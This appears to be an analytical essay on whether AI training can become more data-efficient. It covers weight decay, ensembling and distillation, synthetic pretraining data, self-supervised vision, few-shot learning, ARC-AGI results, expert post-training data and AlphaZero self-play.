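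Whether to repeat text or buy more also depends on its price. In Bryant and Liu's calculations, the cheapest plan matches Chinchilla's when data is free, and uses a smaller dataset and more passes as the price of data rises. This is probably more relevant to worked examples written by specialists, who charge by the hour, than to web pages, which cost little to copy.

### Making memorisation harder

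The penalty for repetition comes from overfitting, so methods that discourage memorisation, known as regularisation, should let developers use more passes and larger models. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that recurs throughout the text can survive this pull, but one that helps with only a few sentences tends to fade.

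Developers had usually set weight decay at 0.1, a default from when data was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best setting when a developer has only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times higher than the default.

Kim and colleagues started from a strong baseline. The standard method, repeating the text and enlarging the model for as long as this helped, reached a best loss of 3.75. With weight decay properly tuned, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Models trained from different random starting points learn different patterns from the same text, so the average draws on more patterns than any one model learned.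 As both the number of models and their size increased without limit, the fitted curve levelled off at 3.17.

The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach 3.17, but that result assumes infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues built had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much data. This is still a large saving, and a larger model alone could not have produced it, because the standard method had stopped improving with size.

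An ensemble of eight models takes eight times the compute to run. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this cost through distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a stronger one has generated. They compared three systems:

| System | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model trained directly | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Single model distilled from the ensemble | 300 million | 3.36 |

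The distilled model is one-eighth the size of the ensemble and keeps 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The developer therefore needs most of the extra compute only once, during training.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a task closer to commercial practice, further training an existing three-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a single model that used all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the comparison favors the ensemble, because the model with more data used settings from an earlier study. Changing just one setting, the amount of text processed at a time, raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

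Lovelace and colleagues later studied why strong weight decay works. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty for repetition by about 70%. It also made models slightly worse when they read the text only once, so a developer with plenty of data wouldn't want it. With 250 million tokens and the usual setting, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations didn't help, and perplexity rose from 22.9 to 23.1. With the strong setting, the same doubling lowered perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3. Improvements in data efficiency can therefore also increase the value of compute.

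Xu and colleagues added another form of regularization on top of strong weight decay. At each step, their model processes every passage twice, once as written and once with some of the words hidden at random, and predicts the next word in both. This takes more compute per step but makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised details. They estimate that, for datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data.

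A new design can seem to need less data largely because it was compared with a badly tuned old one. Other researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, do better than the usual design when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result at 257 million parameters with ordinary weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the usual design. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the usual design, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the usual design.

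### What a tenfold saving costs

The largest saving came from Slowrun, a project in which the research company Q Labs trains models on 100 million tokens with few restrictions on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched the performance a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach. This tenfold saving is more than the Chinchilla formula allows, even for an infinitely large model.

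Ensembling can also make longer training worthwhile. According to AI Paper Delta's *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a summary of the project, training beyond 12 passes raised a single model's loss from 3.295 to 3.310 but lowered the ensemble's from 3.185 to 3.166. The individual models overfit in different ways, so averaging cancelled out part of the damage.

We can estimate the price with the formula for training compute. Ten models of 1.8 billion parameters, each reading 100 million tokens 12 times, take about

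6 × (18 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) × 12 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a standard model for 1 billion tokens has 50 million parameters and takes

6 × (50 × 10⁶) × (1 × 10⁹) = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

On these assumptions, Q Labs used a tenth of the data and about 430 times the compute. The compute ratio depends heavily on the choice of standard model. If that model also had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on the billion tokens once, the ensemble would have used only 12 times as much compute. But a developer whose chips are all in use would compare the ensemble with the model that gets the same result with the least compute, so the higher figure is more relevant.

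If saving data takes this much extra compute, as in the kind of trade Nesov had in mind, it wouldn't help the largest AI developers unless they had run out of ways to use their text that need less compute.

### Making new training data from old

Instead of rereading a fixed collection of text, a developer can use it to generate more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did this without help from a stronger model. Their method has three steps:

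1. Search the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it.
2. Train a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give this model documents from the whole collection, and add what it writes to the training data.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes poor use of the connections between them. The generated documents put some of these connections into a form the model can learn from. Yang and colleagues found that the generated documents did more than rephrase the originals and tended to present an original's central idea in a new way.

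In the largest test, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, but with only 50 billion tokens of real text. It did better than a model trained on the same 50 billion tokens 20 times. It also achieved a significant part of the improvement that came from using up to 20 times as much real text.

Yang and colleagues trained the compared models on the same number of tokens, and so with the same compute for the final training run. The method also needs compute to find the pairs, train the writing model and generate the documents. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if nearly all the training text were synthetic, generating it would add roughly a third to the compute for the final run. This is far less than a large ensemble would add.

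A saving that required no extra compute would be better still. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues appeared to have found one. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, all following the same rule, with each cell's next state depending on its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used small random neural networks as the rules, each producing a different kind of moving pattern. Before training a language model on any text, they trained it to predict how these patterns would continue. To do this, it had to infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids, a skill that might also help with language.

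This first stage used only 164 million tokens of patterns. Afterwards, models with up to 3 billion parameters needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the patterns, to reach the same perplexity as models that had skipped it. Their final perplexity was also typically 4% to 6% lower. Since the models were the same size and processed fewer tokens, the method seemed to save both data and compute. It also beat a first stage that used ten times as many tokens of ordinary text.

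However, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) traced much of the gain to how widely the models' random starting parameters varied, which researchers have to choose. With the original settings, the patterns lowered the perplexity of a 400-million-parameter model by 5.4%. Stern and colleagues then reduced the spread of the starting values in the layer that represents tokens from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without patterns by 9.0%, and the versions with and without patterns became indistinguishable.

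They also gave both approaches the same total compute. Using some of it to train on patterns never lowered the final loss on ordinary text, even when the alternative was to reread the same 100 million tokens many times. Adding patterns to a fixed amount of text, which took extra compute, helped with 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but no longer helped with 1 billion.

One reason may be that the models forgot what they had learned. Stern and colleagues found that the models' ability to predict the patterns began to decline as soon as training on text started. Mixing patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the results on text. They also found that restarting part of the training procedure between two stages of ordinary text made the results worse. Earlier studies had included such a restart, which may help explain why patterns had seemed better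 than real text.

Stern and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion parameters, but Lee and colleagues saw the gain increase between 1.6 billion and 3 billion, so the method might still work in larger models. However, the original result is now weak evidence that developers can save data and compute at once.

### From small experiments to the largest models

All of these results come from models far smaller than any that might reach human level. By comparison, Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

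| Work | Most real text in a run (tokens) | Largest single model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 178 billion | 8.7 billion |
| Lee and colleagues | 98 billion | 3 billion |
| Yang and colleagues, synthetic documents | 50 billion | 3 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, main experiments | 6 billion | 1 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, pretraining | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
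| Xu and colleagues | 400 million | 1.4 billion |
| Q Labs | 100 million | 1.8 billion |

Kim and colleagues checked whether their saving shrinks as the dataset grows. They repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same. But even including the original dataset, these sizes span only a factor of eight, and Qwen 3's dataset was more than 20,000 times larger than the biggest of them. The benefit that Stern and colleagues found from patterns disappeared when the amount of text grew just tenfold.

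The compute required is one obstacle to a larger test. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble used models with seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, 40 trillion tokens would require models with 280 trillion parameters, over 50 times Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for the largest current models. Training one such model on the text once would take about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than Nesov projects for the largest run of 2028–2029. Training five of them for 16 passes each would take around 100 times his projection. A developer could use smaller models and fewer passes, but nobody has published how much of the data saving would remain.

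## Checking the claim against self-supervised and few-shot learning

AI developers have already learned to train models with fewer labels. Around 2018, language researchers began pretraining models on large amounts of unlabelled text, and vision researchers soon did something similar with images. If a shortage of labels was holding AI back, progress should have sped up afterwards. It did, but developers also began using far more data and compute, so separating out the effect of needing fewer labels takes some care.

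### When pictures needed labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people sorted into categories. The version most researchers used has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet outperformed all earlier methods on it, and developers then looked for more labelled images to build better vision systems. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2017 researchers were using a private collection of 300 million labelled images.

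These labels carry little information. Choosing one of 1,000 categories gives at most 10 bits, and the label "beagle" doesn't indicate where the dog is or whether it looks ill. A hospital that wanted to find tumours needed doctors to make new labels. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the number of new labels needed, but not to zero.

Captions offered one way around this, since people had already written billions of them for other reasons. A network can learn a lot by matching pictures to their captions, and recent systems trained this way have processed more than 40 billion pairs. Self-supervised learning goes further and uses the pictures alone.

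### How data supplies its own answers

A model can learn from text by predicting every token after the first, so a 1,000-token document provides 999 exercises, which the model can do in one pass. Many teach only grammar, but predicting the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" takes some geography. A film review that begins "I want my two hours back" probably ends with a low rating, so a model can learn to recognise bad reviews before it is given any labelled ones. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Howard and Ruder measured how many labels this saves. They first trained a model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. With 100 labelled examples of a new task, plus unlabelled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many labelled examples.

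Pictures have no next word, so researchers had to invent an exercise. One solution is contrastive learning, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*:

1. Make two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it.
2. Have the network turn every copy into a list of numbers.
3. Adjust the network so that two copies of the same photograph get similar lists, and copies of different photographs get different ones.

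The loss for one copy is

−ln [ *e*^(*s*/τ) / (sum of *e*^(*s*′/τ) over all the other copies) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between the copy and its true partner, *s*′ is its similarity to each of the other copies, including the partner, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and two copies of other photographs have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The three exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, so the network in effect gives the right answer a probability of 6.05/9.99, or 61%, and the loss is 0.50. This is the same loss as in supervised learning, except that the "label" is the copy that came from the same photograph. In practice the network must pick the partner from thousands of copies.

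The alterations bring in some human knowledge. Researchers distort colours to train the network to mostly ignore colour, which is reasonable for recognising dogs but bad for judging whether a tomato is ripe.

### Thirteen labels per category

Chen and colleagues pretrained networks on all of ImageNet's photographs without the labels, then trained them further on 1% of the photographs with labels, fewer than 13 per category. The standard network in these experiments, ResNet-50, has 24 million parameters, and the largest has 795 million.

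| Network and training | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 12,811 | 12.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | 12,811 | 57.9% |
| Largest network, pretrained without labels | 12,811 | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, distilled from a larger network | 12,811 | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, labels only | 1.28 million | 76.6% |

The distilled network used a hundredth of the labels and lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues took no special measures against overfitting for the first row, so the contrast looks somewhat larger than it is.

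The network used more compute to make up for having fewer labels, and it still used just as many photographs. It trained on all 1.28 million of them 800 times each, compared with 90 times in ordinary supervised training. It also had to be large, at least until it was distilled. Chen and colleagues found that a network with ten times the parameters needed about a tenth as many labels for the same accuracy.

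DINOv3, a vision model that Meta released in August 2025, uses a related self-supervised method on a much larger scale, with 6.7 billion parameters. One copy of the network, the student, receives small pieces of a picture and learns to match what another copy, the teacher, produces from larger pieces. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so the method needs no labels.

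Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They used an earlier model to group these by visual similarity, then drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion, about 1,300 times as many as in ImageNet. The model they trained performs about as well as caption-trained models at recognising what a picture shows. It does considerably better at tasks that need detail at each point, such as outlining objects, and developers can use it for these without retraining the main network. The method also works on satellite images, which rarely come with captions.

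Even here, people's earlier work in sorting photographs helped. The team added pictures resembling those in existing research collections, and 10% of the training steps used only ImageNet photographs, without their labels. In a shorter trial, training on the full mixture scored 2.4 percentage points higher on ImageNet than training on unselected Instagram pictures, and 17 points higher on a collection of plant and animal species.

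### Learning a task inside the prompt

Pretraining on text also reduces the need for labelled data in another way. A user can put a few examples in the prompt, say four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then add a fifth review. A model trained to continue text will tend to write the missing word. The examples affect the calculations for that prompt but don't change the model's parameters, so it retains nothing from them afterwards.

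OpenAI's GPT-3 made this method famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues describe a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. An earlier model, BERT-Large, scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples. The best systems scored 89.0, but they were trained specifically for these tests and GPT-3 was not.

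Its results on addition show more clearly what the examples contributed.

| Task | No examples | One example | Dozens of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 66% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 1% | 4% | 9% |

Probably the examples mainly showed the model which task to do, and pretraining limited how well it could do it. If the model had learned how to carry digits from the examples, five-digit sums should not have been so much harder than three-digit ones.

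Min, Lyu and colleagues found direct evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". Accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples helped by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect. This would be a strange kind of learning, since a person taught with wrong answers would do worse.

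Larger models started to learn from the labels in their prompts. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed every label in the prompt. Small models kept giving the usual answers, while large ones followed the reversed labels. Larger models therefore used the data in the prompt more efficiently, even though they were not pretrained on less data.

### Games nobody has explained

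A test can separate learning from recall only if its tasks are unlike anything in the training data. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, designed the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the second version in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

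Part of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked, potentially millions of times. The test puzzles would then look familiar even if none had leaked, so a system could appear to learn from three examples when it had already practised on a vast number of similar puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly used ARC's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

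The third version, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. To avoid games that were too alike, the designers rejected pairs if one short program could solve both games. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. An action is the game's equivalent of a training example, so the test comes close to measuring data efficiency directly. The score doesn't count the reasoning a model does between actions.

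| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's competition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

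OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. Some of the early failures therefore happened because the model did not remember what it had already worked out, and more training data would not have been the obvious remedy.

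In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to major innovation were still well out of reach. The claim about adaptation now needs revising, though the question of innovation remains open. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation observed it turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and tracking events in its own shorthand.

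A smaller system did well without any training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 176 billion parameters. The agent tries short bursts of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices, including reinforcement learning in some versions, rather than to any single advance in learning.

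All these systems learn a new game from little experience, but they start with models already trained on an enormous amount of data. That fits the pattern since GPT-3, in which heavy pretraining and post-training made learning from a few examples possible. It also counts against the idea that developers must make *training* data-efficient before AI can adapt quickly, since they got efficient adaptation on these games while using more data and compute for training.

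A few researchers are trying the opposite approach and training small models from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a model on roughly 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC-AGI but only 7% on the second. CompressARC uses no pretraining or outside data and learns each puzzle separately. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 20–34% on the first version and 4% on the second. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second version, more than ten times o3's score in 2025.

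These results show that a model can score well on such puzzles without training on internet text. However, the puzzles require very little background knowledge, and most jobs require a lot. An accountant, for example, has to know tax law, which a small model can't learn from grid puzzles.

### Data saved on the second task

Pretraining on one kind of data can reduce how much of another kind a model needs. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this saving by teaching models to predict programs in the Python language. Some models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from nothing. The researchers then asked how much extra Python an untrained model of the same size would need to match a pretrained one. When Python data was scarce, the answer followed a simple formula:

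*T* = 19,000 × *F*^0.18 × *N*^0.38

*T* is the amount of extra Python that would have helped the model as much as pretraining did, *F* is the amount of Python the model was trained on (both in characters), and *N* is its number of parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, *T* is about 142 million characters, so pretraining made the small dataset as useful as one about 475 times its size. With 30 million characters of Python, *T* rises to 326 million, but the multiplier falls to about 12. Because *T* grows much more slowly than *F*, transfer helps most when a developer has very little data for the new task. Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could slightly hurt performance when Python was plentiful, because the pretrained model adapted less easily than one trained from scratch.

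Larger models transfer more from the same pretraining. The exponent of 0.38 means that a model with ten times the parameters transfers 2.4 times as much. This is one way the growth of models since 2018 reduced the need for task-specific data.

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues showed how small the second dataset can be. They took a model with 65 billion parameters, already trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and trained it further on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. When the team added 30 example conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer exchanges rose from 45% to 76%. They concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and that the later examples mainly teach it which style of answer to give.

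LIMO, by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), extended this idea from style to mathematical reasoning. The team trained Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about 800 problems with detailed solutions. It scored 63% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. An earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples had scored 6.5%.

The most informative test in the LIMO work, though a less famous one, used the same 800 examples to train an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5, which reached only about 9%. The newer model had read far more text, including more mathematics, so the 800 examples seem to have drawn out a skill it mostly had already. The team had also selected the problems from a pool of millions, and stronger AI systems had written the solutions. The figure of 800 examples covers only the last step, so it is misleading as a measure of what it took to build the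 skill.

### Adding up the cost

The following table puts these language systems side by side. They did different tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

| System | Examples for the task | Tokens processed in pretraining | Pretraining compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, 2018 | 125,000 | 250 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 32 per task in the prompt | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
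| LIMO's base model, 2024 | 800 | 18 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ |

BERT's 250 billion tokens came from repeated passes over about 3.3 billion words, so the amount of distinct text grew much faster than the counts in the token column. From BERT-Large to LIMO's base model, compute rose about 7,000-fold, while examples per task fell by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

One way to read this history is that removing the need for labels made the progress possible. Nobody could have written a labelled dataset for every question people now ask a chatbot, since most of those questions were unknown in advance. With self-supervision, a single training run could serve thousands of tasks, and each extra dollar spent on computing improved all of them. On this reading, the history is one piece of evidence for the claim, because AI arrived sooner when it needed fewer labels.

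Another interpretation is that these methods only moved the work elsewhere. In *More learning, less data*, Gu calls it an open secret that most of the work on today's large models goes into the data rather than the design of the network. He thinks this is a symptom of inefficient learning, because people have to prepare data that the model can't sort out for itself. In his view, some of the hand-engineering that deep learning was supposed to abolish has reappeared elsewhere, for example in the rules for splitting text into tokens.

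A rough calculation helps decide between them. If Meta had paid people to label all 1,689 million of DINOv3's selected pictures, at five seconds each, the work would have taken about 2.3 million hours, or nearly 1,200 people working for a year. At $15 an hour, it would have cost $35 million, which a company of Meta's size could afford. So the number of simple labels needed was not an absolute barrier in vision. But those labels would have given only one category name per picture, which is little help with outlining objects or measuring distances. The larger gain from dropping labels was that developers no longer had to decide beforehand what the system was for.

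I think the first reading is right about the 2010s, but for a reason that limits what it implies for today. Dropping labels replaced labelers' time, which was scarce, with resources that were then abundant. The web was full of unused text, and companies were spending little on training compared with what they could afford. A new method that saves data by using more compute would now need more of what the largest developers are already short of.

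### People return in post-training

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as being useful. Asked a question, it may respond with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper. To fix this, developers went back to paying people for data, and they now use four main kinds:

- **Demonstrations** are model answers that a person writes from scratch.
- **Preference judgements** record which of two or more answers a person thinks is better.
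- **Rubrics** list what a good answer must contain, so that a program or another model can grade attempts.
- **Expert-written tasks** are realistic assignments, often with files, tools and a way of checking the result.

Early training on human feedback used little data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and compared model answers for about 33,000. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the largest version with reinforcement learning took under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

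The quantities soon grew. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, a 2023 model, but stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. It set aside millions of lower-quality examples from outside datasets and got better results with its own carefully written ones.

The work also became more specialised. Most people can say which of two poems they prefer, but only a doctor can reliably grade advice about a drug interaction. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, has 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, written with the help of 262 physicians. Although HealthBench is for testing models, training with rubrics requires similar work.

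Several companies now specialise in supplying such people. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for its rival Scale AI. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At those rates, Mercor pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, equivalent to some 2,200 people working full time, and spends nearly $550 million a year. These figures are over a year old, and the market has kept growing. Dwarkesh Patel expects the industry's revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars a year soon.

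Patel sees this spending as evidence that AI companies haven't made much progress on data efficiency in training. He thinks they have mostly widened the range of things their models train on. He points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, while a pretrained model still seems to need a comparable amount of help for each skill. This is a better comparison than one between a newborn and an untrained network, because the educated person and the pretrained model both start with broad prior learning.

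The ARC Prize Foundation reached a similar view from its tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work when the base model knows enough about the field and answers can be checked exactly. Assembling the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so investment goes first to fields where it will be profitable. Human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of the field in the same way.

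But what companies buy is weak evidence of what a model needs. A developer spending tens of billions of dollars on compute will keep hiring experts as long as their examples improve the model even slightly. If the first 20 lawyers supplied most of the benefit and the next 200 made the model slightly more reliable, the job listings would look the same as if all 220 were essential. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill also includes people who write grading criteria and tests, which a company would want even if its model learned quickly.

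LIMA, LIMO and Llama 2 suggest that after a modest number of good examples, adding more helps far less. The ARC-AGI-3 results go further, since the best models worked out each game with no expert to explain it. Patel could fairly reply that the games are short, give immediate feedback and require almost no background knowledge. Valuing a company has none of these advantages, and mistakes may not show for years.

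The failure of the older Qwen model supports Patel on another point. A small set of examples works when the base model already has most of the skill, and someone had to supply the data for that earlier training. The number of experts needed to teach a new skill probably varies a great deal. A few dozen examples may be enough for a new style of report, but developers may need hundreds of experts, as Patel says, for a trade that has left almost no written record, because the base model will have learned little about it.

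## Checking the claim against self-play and reinforcement learning

In a few fields, developers have stopped using human examples. The clearest case is Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion, was initially trained on thousands of games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and was far stronger after three days of training. Removing the need for human data produced a better Go program sooner. Whether the same can happen in other fields depends on what DeepMind used in place of human games.

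### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. The parameters start at random values, so at first the program plays nonsense. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop that improves it:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead by simulating many possible continuations. It spends most of the simulations on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions.
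2. It chooses its move according to how many simulations each option attracted. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to what happened.
4. The better network makes the next search better, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

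DeepMind later turned this program into AlphaZero, which uses the same loop for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss for each position as

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

plus a term for weight decay. Here *v* is the result the network predicted and *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). For each move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the share of simulations that the move attracted.

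Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. AlphaZero then runs 800 simulations, of which 200 try the first move, 560 the second and 40 the third, so the targets are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The part of the loss for the moves is about 1.10. If the network predicted a result of 0.1 and the program went on to win, the part for the result is 0.81. Training then makes the network give the second move a higher probability in similar positions. In ordinary supervised learning, an expert would have had to label the second move as best, but AlphaZero uses compute to generate the labels itself through search.

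AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself during its three-day run, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days of training, it overtook AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

The two programs differed in other ways, so DeepMind also ran a more controlled test, training one network on professional games and another by self-play, with the same search for both. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the human-trained network levelled off after about 40 hours at roughly 3,500 Elo. The self-play network ended up about 500 points higher, which should be enough to win about 95% of games between them. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win. Training on human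 games helped at first but later limited the network, because it was learning to copy players who were weaker than it could become.

AlphaZero's results were similar. The table gives its record over 100 games against each opponent. Stockfish and Elmo were the leading chess and shogi programs.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
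| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If AlphaZero played at a steady rate, it played about 19 million games in the four hours it took to overtake Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

### What replaced the human games

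DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game. The program used them to work out the position after any move, to tell when a game had ended, and to score it. Simulation and scoring were therefore perfectly accurate and took almost no computation.

The rest of the replacement was compute. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so nearly 99% of the chips were making data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero used about 2,000 TPUs to generate games, and comments that most researchers probably could not afford to repeat the work.

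*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that self-play lets compute replace data, but only where competition between two agents produces the data the task requires. Two copies of a sales program that negotiated with each other a million times a day would become good at persuading each other, but might learn little about customers.

Self-play games take compute to generate, so needing fewer of them usually helps even a developer that is short of chips. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a Go program that needed about 50 times less computation than comparable methods. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards, it surpassed a program that had used thousands of them for two weeks. Much of the improvement came from techniques that might work on other problems, though some applied only to Go. *Artificial Scientific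 Discovery* reports that a program for Othello, a simpler game, reached the level of the best human players after training on ordinary hardware and free cloud services.

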